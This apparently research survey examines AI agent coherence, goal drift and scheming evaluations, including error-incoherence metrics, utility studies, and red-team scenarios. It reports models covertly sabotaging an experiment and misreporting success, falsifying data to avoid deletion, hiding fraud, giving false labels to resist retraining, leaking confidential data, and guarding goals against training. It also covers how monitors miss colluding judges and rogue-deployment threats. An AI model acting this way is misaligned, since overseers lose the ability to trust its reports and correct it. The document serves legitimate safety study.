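Even if misalignment spread from one agent to another only some of the time, it would matter to anyone relying on several agents to fail independently. Suppose one agent in the plan to corrupt a safety experiment has a 0.1% chance of becoming misaligned, and each of the others then has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of following the one before it. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000. That is much closer to the one in a thousand for a shared trigger than to the one in a billion for independent failures.

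Redwood Research found that only Anthropic, among the developers whose reports it examined, had explicitly discussed this kind of spread for a particular model. Redwood agreed with most of Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview but objected that the overall risk assessment did not use that analysis. It wants Anthropic to add a separate pathway for spread between instances, and to consider whether a model's motives stay the same throughout its use rather than assume they do.

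Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos Preview wasn't careful or strategic enough to carry out a long plan without someone noticing. Redwood Research largely agrees but doesn't expect this to hold for long. An agent that plans poorly can also still imitate, continuing a pattern in the text it reads without any plan to spread it. Redwood Research expects that the traits current models might spread by imitation would mostly be minor or easy to notice. It is unconvinced by the argument that a developer's earlier models never spread misalignment in this way if each new model is more capable than the last, because it expects greater capability to make deliberate spread possible.

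## Measuring whether agents have consistent goals and preferences

A misaligned agent could deliberately spread a goal only if it kept that goal itself, and researchers disagree about whether more capable agents are more consistent in this way. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that coherence improves with scale, because larger models have preferences that fit together better, and with training, because developers now train models to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. Sohl-Dickstein expected the opposite, based on his small survey, and then helped test the idea on language models at Anthropic. Both sides have data, but much of the disagreement comes from using "coherence" for different measurements.

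### How error-incoherence works

Anthropic's measure starts from a model's mistakes. The researchers give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is then:

error-incoherence = variance / error

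The measure ranges from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when the model is right on average and all of its error comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a server agent has to complete a backup. Success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, the target is 1, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The squared error is 0 after a success and 1 after a failure, so the average error is 1 − p. The average outcome is p, which misses the target by 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². That leaves p(1 − p) for the variance, and:

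error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that completes nine backups out of ten scores 0.9, close to the erratic end of the scale, even if it deliberately sabotaged the tenth. An agent that fails every run scores 0, whether it is a saboteur or an honest agent that lacks a password it needs to make the backup.

Anthropic scores its coding tasks the same way. Each unit test, a small automatic check on the agent's code, either passes or fails, so the error-incoherence for any one test equals its pass rate.

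The measure is more informative across several tasks. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its runs across ten equally common tasks. Its error-incoherence is 0.9 if it fails one run in ten on every task, and 0 if it always fails one task and never fails the others. The measure shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A saboteur that always destroys the audit log and does everything else properly would score 0, but one that chose its targets at random, so that the damage looked like a bug, would score 0.9.

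When a question has several wrong answers, the score also depends on how a model's errors are spread among them. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time on a question with four options. One always makes the same wrong choice when it errs, and the other spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. With squared error, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.6. Anthropic's main multiple-choice results instead use a formula based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities, but it reports that squared error gives similar results.

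### What happened as tasks and models grew

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and worked as agents to repair faults in real software (SWE-bench). They also answered questions about topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question.

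Error-incoherence rose on every kind of task as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts at their median length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

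Anthropic also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Anthropic interprets this as the models learning what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming at it. This experiment is the paper's most direct test of the hot mess theory, but it is also the furthest from a real agent, because the researchers set a single correct goal and trained the models only on examples of pursuing it.

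Averaging several answers to the same question (ensembling) makes errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini on GPQA and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging six of its answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence to about 0.33. This works well for exam questions, but an agent can't repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a log, and average the results.

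### Objections and replies

One published criticism of the paper is that its emphasis is selective, because consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments that varied size. In another model family, Google's Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence rose in both the survey and the optimiser test. Anthropic's revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which seems fair.

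The same critic objects that a high score needn't mean unreliable behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias would score above 0.99, although it would hardly ever be wrong. The authors accept that the measure describes only the make-up of the errors, not how many there are or how consistent the successful runs are. One of them has suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

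*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reanalysed the experiments' raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. The backup example shows how this can happen. If the agent's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, the chance that two runs end the same way rises from 52% to 82%, so the agent becomes more consistent by that measure even though its error-incoherence also rises, from 0.6 to 0.9. Both figures are correct, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with backups would care much more about the chance that two runs end the same way.

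The critic also complains that the paper more or less assumes deceptive schemers away. The author who replied says that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it would reliably bring about an outcome that nobody wanted and so would show up as bias. This is true of a schemer that acts whenever it gets the same task, but not of an agent that sabotages one run in ten, or of one that behaves perfectly in every test and so makes no errors to analyse. The measure can therefore provide evidence against the presence of a schemer that fails the same way every time, but a high score is no evidence that an agent lacks a hidden goal.

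Another critic objects to the comparison between long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would scatter more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. A model may also reason for longer when it is already unsure, in which case length would be a symptom of the scatter. Anthropic's own results give this some support. When the researchers deliberately allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The correlation between length and incoherence looks solid, but telling an agent to think less would probably not make it more consistent.

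A lower success rate can raise or lower error-incoherence, so a commenter was too quick to call the finding trivial on the grounds that harder tasks naturally produce more random mistakes. On a single unit test, error-incoherence falls along with the pass rate, but over a set of tasks it can rise as the success rate falls. For example, an agent that always fails one task in ten and never fails the others scores 0, but if its success rate on the other nine drops to 90%, its score rises to about 0.43.

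### Choices between outcomes

An agent can make scattered mistakes and still have consistent preferences, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and counted how often the models chose each outcome.

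They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning such counts into utilities. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treats every choice as a comparison of two random draws:

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the gap between the outcomes into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent in the sense that its choices fit a single ranking.

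The fit improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, which a money pump exploits. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank two outcomes, so this method can't detect the preferential gaps that matter to Thornley. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of allowing a neutral answer in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues compared the same countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some of them. On a five-point scale with a neutral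 answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

These results are compatible, because GPT-4o may have a consistent leaning that appears only when a researcher forces it to choose. But an agent that treats the countries equally whenever it can is not pursuing that leaning as a goal. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so their test casts doubt on the interpretation of the original result more than on its calculations.

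Small changes in format can also change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. This often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the choice of prompt can strengthen or suppress a preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* describes other recent work that found a more basic failure, in which models, however capable, often stop choosing their preferred option when it is made even better.

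### The same choice in a different job

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices during different tasks. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or while answering a bare question. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices.

The broad order of preferences was similar across contexts. Rankings of 50 outcomes from any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. However, on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life to a model, also varied, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself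 above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions in the Reddit post, the news article or the bare question.

Random noise can't explain most of this. In a companion experiment on preferences between countries, Llama 3.3 70B's preferences differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% between wordings of the question and 5% between sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. All five models shifted in the same direction in some contexts. Someone who knows the context can predict how such an agent will behave, so it fits the assumption of context-dependent behaviour better than the assumption of an erratic agent.

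Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. More capable models may therefore be more coherent within one context but less coherent across contexts. However, the study doesn't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants to read. A model drafting a Reddit post may be expressing preferences it doesn't hold, as a novelist does when writing a greedy character.

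### Whether preferences affect effort

Models' rankings of outcomes would matter much more for safety if the models worked to bring about the outcomes they ranked highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

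The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since a direct appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. When the prize would fund something obviously harmful, the pieces won only 40.5% of the time against pieces with no stated cause.

This is good evidence against reading a fitted utility function as a list of goals. It doesn't show that models' values never affect their work, because the harmful causes did affect it. A model might also care about an outcome but doubt that an essay competition would bring it about. A schemer would have little reason to reveal its real aim in a survey, or to work harder for a prize it thought was fictional.

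### Staying with a goal over a long task

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as a task goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different shares, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was following. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed it towards the other goal, but never ordered it to switch.

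The drift score compares the agent's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour in a run without pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% with pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run.

Drift depended heavily on the instructions. When they only stated a profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted most. Drift fell sharply when the instructions also said that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

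In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares after the switch in all 240 runs, including runs of more than 100,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the gap between the instructions and the switch with one repeated token had little effect, so distance alone didn't explain it, but filling the gap with examples of the agent replying in gibberish had a much larger effect. They concluded that the agents were mainly continuing a pattern in their own history, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

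Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B through 30 rounds of pressure, using more explicit instructions, and found almost no drift. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its assigned goal. Several continued the drift, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal. When GPT-4o mini's history also included a long period of legitimately pursuing the other goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

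Some models failed by continuing the earlier agent's trades. Others recognised the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but never sold the shares they had inherited. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the goal in a model's instructions halfway through its own run. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning enabled switched to the new one.

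This is relevant to Redwood Research's worry that misalignment could spread by imitation. The inheriting models had no harmful goal and no plan to acquire one, but a record of another agent's conduct was enough to change how they behaved. However, the results varied a lot from run to run, so this kind of inheritance is far from reliable. The experiment also passed on a simple preference for one set of shares, which is much easier to imitate than a secret plan.

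Abandoning an assigned goal can also be a sign of consistent preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. They tended to violate instructions more as a task went on. Someone who knew how developers had trained these agents might call them stubborn, even though they would seem unstable to an observer who knew only their instructions.

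### How fully an agent uses its abilities

An agent can keep its goal in view and make little effort to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

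Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the 3 cm improvement over random choice that its abilities allow. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully, so the measure is closer to propensity than to capability.

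The difficult term is the result a model would get if it fully used its abilities. The researchers estimated it by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful model would take several. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a height, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall a tower it should be able to build with errors of that size.

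Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Urging a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap somewhat but didn't close it.

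The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. However, all four tasks involved stacking blocks. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief, so a model with a low score could have been very consistently pursuing a competing aim of finishing quickly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both a model's behaviour and whether its internal activity contains information about its goal. The agent it tested coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it.

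### Why one result doesn't carry over to another

The studies vary different things, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the next.

| Measure | What the researchers vary | Kind of coherence | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence (Anthropic) | Repeated runs of one task | Across runs, in errors only | Mixed |
| Fitted utilities (Mazeika and colleagues) | The pair of outcomes | Across questions | Rises with scale |
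| Utilities by context (Trhlik and colleagues) | The job the model is doing | Across contexts | May fall with capability |
| Goal drift (Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues) | Length, pressure and history | Over time | Newer models drift less, but many inherit drift |
| Goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | Part of a task or the whole | Effort within a task | No strong link |

A trading agent could keep to its goal for 100,000 tokens and still lose money in a different way each time, which would give it no drift but high error-incoherence. A model could rank 500 outcomes without any circular preferences and still make no effort to bring any of them about, as Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest. The effect of reasoning also depends on the measure. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probability estimates agree with one another. For example, if a model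 gives a disk a 50% chance of being faulty, and a backup an 80% chance of failing if the disk is faulty and a 20% chance if it isn't, it should give the backup a 50% chance of failing overall. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how consistent their estimates were, and their persistent inconsistencies were unrelated to the length of their reasoning.

The studies of drift and goal-directedness are also limited as tests for a strategic adversary, because they measure only loyalty to a goal that the researchers assigned. An agent with a secret aim could trade shares exactly as instructed to avoid attention, and it would score zero for drift. Menon and colleagues point out that training agents to resist drift would also remove an obstacle to deception, since a deceptive agent would currently struggle to keep to its plan over a long task.

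## What tests for scheming show about consistency

An agent that hides its aims could pass a drift test, so researchers who study scheming instead put an agent in a simulated job, give it a reason and an opportunity to work covertly against the people it serves, and count how often it does. A model that schemes in such a test may have a stable disposition to scheme, or it may be reacting to something in the setting.

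### Small changes with large effects

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave agents four realistic jobs in which scheming could help them survive, gain resources or protect their goals. In one, the agent summarises budget options for a user, and the most cost-effective option is to delete the agent. The researchers ran most versions of each job 100 times.

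Without encouragement, only Gemini 3 Pro schemed, even when the incentives were strongest. It falsified the budget data in 3% of runs. The researchers then added short passages to the agent's instructions that encouraged it to be independent and goal-directed, though it could still do the whole job honestly. Most passages taken from commercial products made little difference, but one from the AI browser Comet raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%. Passages that other researchers had written for earlier tests raised it to 91%.

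Changes to the agent's tools had stranger effects. When the researchers kept the Comet passage but removed the tool for editing files, the scheming rate fell from 59% to 7%. When they removed every tool, it was 63%. If the agent had simply needed the editing tool to cheat, removing every tool should also have produced a low rate. Unlike Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini Flash and Grok 4 schemed less when they had tools. A developer who tested only the version without the editing tool would have badly underestimated how often the agent schemed in the others.

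In other tests, scheming also depended on the setting. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built tempting opportunities to scheme into coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. Gemini models didn't scheme there unprompted, but sometimes did when their instructions encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that more capable models schemed more often, but that rates varied greatly from task to task. The released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed half as often as an early version when the instructions didn't push a goal, but there was no significant difference between the two when the instructions stated a goal forcefully.

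### Four cases from the summer of 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched simulated workplaces for situations in which leading models misbehave. They describe four.

In the first, an agent at an AI developer objects to an experiment because it might remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The project lead overrules the agent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment do nothing, reported success, and admitted this only when the lead asked pointed questions. Most other models that interfered did so openly, for example by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team.

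In the second case, a founder is closing a company and wants to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. Deception here serves the user, so the agent needs no goal of its own to deceive. GPT-5.5's behavior varied widely between runs. In some it altered the records, in another it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Some of this inconsistency may arise because another AI model plays the humans in these scenarios, so no two runs unfold identically.

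In the third case, models act as judges and label whether another model obeyed its operator. In every transcript the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The judges were told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and Claude models often gave the false label.

In the last case, Claude Opus 4.5 works for a fictional version of Anthropic and finds that a public safety claim is misleading. Leadership tells it to drop the matter. After failing to reach outsiders itself, it gives a hesitant employee the evidence and helps her word an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies. The experimenters had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching automatically, so they counted how often a model itself sent confidential information to outsiders.

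| Case | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Covert or disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with an experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 of 20 runs | Claude Opus 4.7, 2 of 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 covert, 8 disclosed. Ten of the other 11 models: all disclosed. Kimi K2.6: one covert |
| Altering records to hide fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none | Hidden from investors at the user's request |
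| Giving a false label | Claude Mythos Preview, 85.6% of 90 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.1% | Covert, since the label itself gives no warning |
| Sending confidential information out | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, none | Unauthorised, whether or not the model admitted it |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers refined their scenarios against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and chose transcripts for the labelling test that involved values Claude models tend to defend. The table is still evidence against treating scheming as a general trait that some models have more of than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment covertly far more than any other model but was the most reliable judge in the labelling test, while Mythos Preview's close relatives gave many false labels but never sabotaged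 the experiment in secret. What a model will deceive people about seems to depend on what it objects to.

### Role-play or strategy

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that experiments like these are weak evidence of scheming. It compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers reported that the apes produced remarkable sentences. The best-known sentence from a chimpanzee called Nim was 16 signs long and repeated a request for an orange. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and analysed every exchange with Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

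A test scenario may prompt a model in much the same way. Researchers typically give the model the role of a company's assistant with an urgent goal, then block the honest ways of reaching it and leave a dishonest one open. Models have learned from a lot of human writing about schemers, so they can continue such a story convincingly. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves offstage. The jump from 3% to 59% fits this reading well, since Gemini 3 Pro cited the Comet passage in its reasoning to justify deceiving the user.

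However, a strategist would also behave differently in different settings. A burglar who breaks in only when the owners are away leaves most houses alone, but isn't acting at random. A strategic agent should scheme when it has a lot to gain, its action is likely to make a difference and detection is unlikely, so its rate of scheming could range from almost zero to almost 100%. We would expect a low baseline from an agent that is waiting for a better moment. Hopman and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable schemer to decide that the opportunities in their tests aren't worth the risk. We therefore can't tell from variation alone whether an agent is strategic or erratic.

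Role-play can also do harm, because an agent that plays a saboteur on a real server deletes real files. If role-play is the right explanation, the main reassurance is that the behaviour should end with the scenario, which makes a plan spanning many sessions less likely.

### Separating incentives from wording

To tell the two readings apart, researchers have to change what the agent stands to gain while keeping the wording the same, and then change the wording while keeping the gain the same. Suppose the audit log either does or doesn't record the server agent's unauthorised login, and the agent's instructions either are plain or include a line telling it to act boldly. The table gives invented numbers of runs in which the agent deletes the log, out of 100 for each version.

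| | Incriminating log, plain wording | Incriminating log, bold wording | Harmless log, plain wording | Harmless log, bold wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that follows its incentives | 40 | 42 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent that follows the wording | 4 | 41 | 3 | 40 |

Both agents delete the log about 40 times when the log is incriminating and the wording is bold, so testing that version alone couldn't distinguish them. A real agent might respond to changes in both the log and the wording, and the researchers could then compare the sizes of the two effects.

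The labelling experiment comes closest to this design. Lynch and colleagues changed the stated consequence so that the label "compliant" would now discourage the labelled behaviour, which would strengthen refusals in future models. The transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same. Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Both versions mention training and negative examples, so an association with those topics can't explain the difference, and the judges were responding to the effect their labels would have.

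The effect also appeared in longer tasks. When models audited another model through a whole simulated conversation and then labelled it, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the false label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the three gave a false label in 30 runs.

The wording also mattered. Under a stricter definition of compliance, which said that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's false labels fell to 6.7%, and in 75.6% of attempts it gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose. The looser definition let judges argue that a model which refused a bad order was complying with some higher instruction. Many of them seem to have needed such an excuse, much as people cheat more readily when they can justify it. But the excuse was not the only factor. Under the looser definition, Opus 4.8 still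 gave the false label in 16.7% of attempts when the researchers offered an explicit option to decline.

This is good evidence that some models act to influence certain outcomes, and that the same goal can affect their behaviour in more than one kind of task. We can learn little from it about long-term planning, because a judge only has to give one label, with no follow-up.

The budget experiment is harder to interpret. Removing the threat of deletion cut Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate from 59% to 3%, and making its analysis one input among many cut it to 7%. These results look strategic, but removing the threat removes both an incentive to scheme and a strong cue for a story about an AI that fights to survive. More surprisingly, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes raised scheming, by up to 25%. The agent's reasoning suggested that the remark had reminded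 it that it could edit the spreadsheet first, and Hopman and colleagues conclude that association explains the behaviour better than coherent strategy does. They may be right, but an agent that had already decided to lie would also have more reason to alter a spreadsheet the user was going to check.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for a third explanation, that the model is wavering between contradictory instructions. In some shutdown tests, the model receives instructions both to finish its work at all costs and to switch itself off. Researchers could create the same kind of conflict about desserts by telling a model to recommend one and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers equally often in both tests, there is no need to assume that it wants to survive.

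### Reasoning about future training

The strongest recent signs of longer-range thinking come from models that reason about how training will change them. The goal-guarding schemer that Carlsmith describes would have to reason this way. Some of the judges did so when their instructions mentioned training, and one Opus 4.8 judge objected to "training future versions of me".

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes reasoning noticed during a review of routine behavioural tests at Apollo Research. When deciding what to do, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, occasionally took into account that a misaligned act might be reinforced and so become more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The tests didn't mention training or future models, so the scenario didn't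 supply the idea directly.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman point out that a model could use the same reasoning to protect a misaligned goal. Their best guess is that the behavior grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during training. If so, it may have begun as a habit that helped the model score well, with no lasting goal behind it.

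Such reasoning doesn't always determine what the model does. OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its output to be left out of training. At other times it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

Even when a model acts on such reasoning, its motive can be unclear. Suppose a model in training faces a question where the expected answer differs from the one it believes is right. It gives the expected answer, reasoning that this will stop training from changing its values. A model that only wanted a high score would have given the same answer. The two motives would lead to different answers if the highest-scoring answer were also the one most likely to change the model's values. If a model gave up the higher score in that situation, across many differently worded tasks, that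 would be much stronger evidence of a stable goal than GLM-5.3's reasoning.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is. In work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed the internal representation of this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

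Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI warns that a model may realise it is in an alignment test but misjudge what the test rewards. If it concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, it may comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise have refused. A model might also do something terrible because it thinks the whole situation is fictional.

Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion of being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely, and the model may have had suspicions that it didn't voice.

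Awareness of being tested also varies widely between models. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for recognising a test and adjusting its behaviour, compared with 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's lower score to weaker reasoning.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study that showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from tests. A model that can sort transcripts correctly needn't apply this knowledge to its own situation, just as software that distinguishes indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't detect where its own computer is. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is more informative because the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and measured the effect on its behaviour.

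### False alarms and missed schemes

Someone also has to decide which runs contain scheming, and some errors come from how scheming is defined. In one study of models that cheated at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a move might just be a bad one.

AI monitors sometimes miss scheming and sometimes raise false alarms. In a small experiment, *Scheming toy environment incompetent client*, more capable monitors generally caught more scheming. Letting the monitors read the agent's private reasoning made them report scheming more often, but also raised the share of false alarms.

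False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. If a monitor wrongly flags 3% of honest runs, a true rate of zero would be measured as 3%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's baseline in the budget test. A true rate of 59% would be measured as about 60%. For the three baseline runs, however, Hopman and colleagues could cite reasoning in which the agent recognised that its own deletion was the most cost-effective option.

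Missed schemes are more dangerous when the monitor and the agent have the same values. The false labels in the judging experiment were errors of this kind, since the judges reported that the other model had not refused when they knew it had. Lynch and colleagues worry that a research agent might sabotage an experiment it objects to, and that a judge might keep quiet because it shares the objection. Adding judges helps much less in that case, because judges that share a motive tend to miss the same sabotage.

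## What real incidents show about agents' motives

In a test for scheming, the researchers decide what the agent stands to gain. Misbehaviour outside such tests is better evidence of what an agent pursues on its own, though investigators have to work out the motive afterwards. The broadest attempt to do this so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

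METR assessed the risk of one harm, a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided its evidence into means (the harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

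### A motive without a lasting goal

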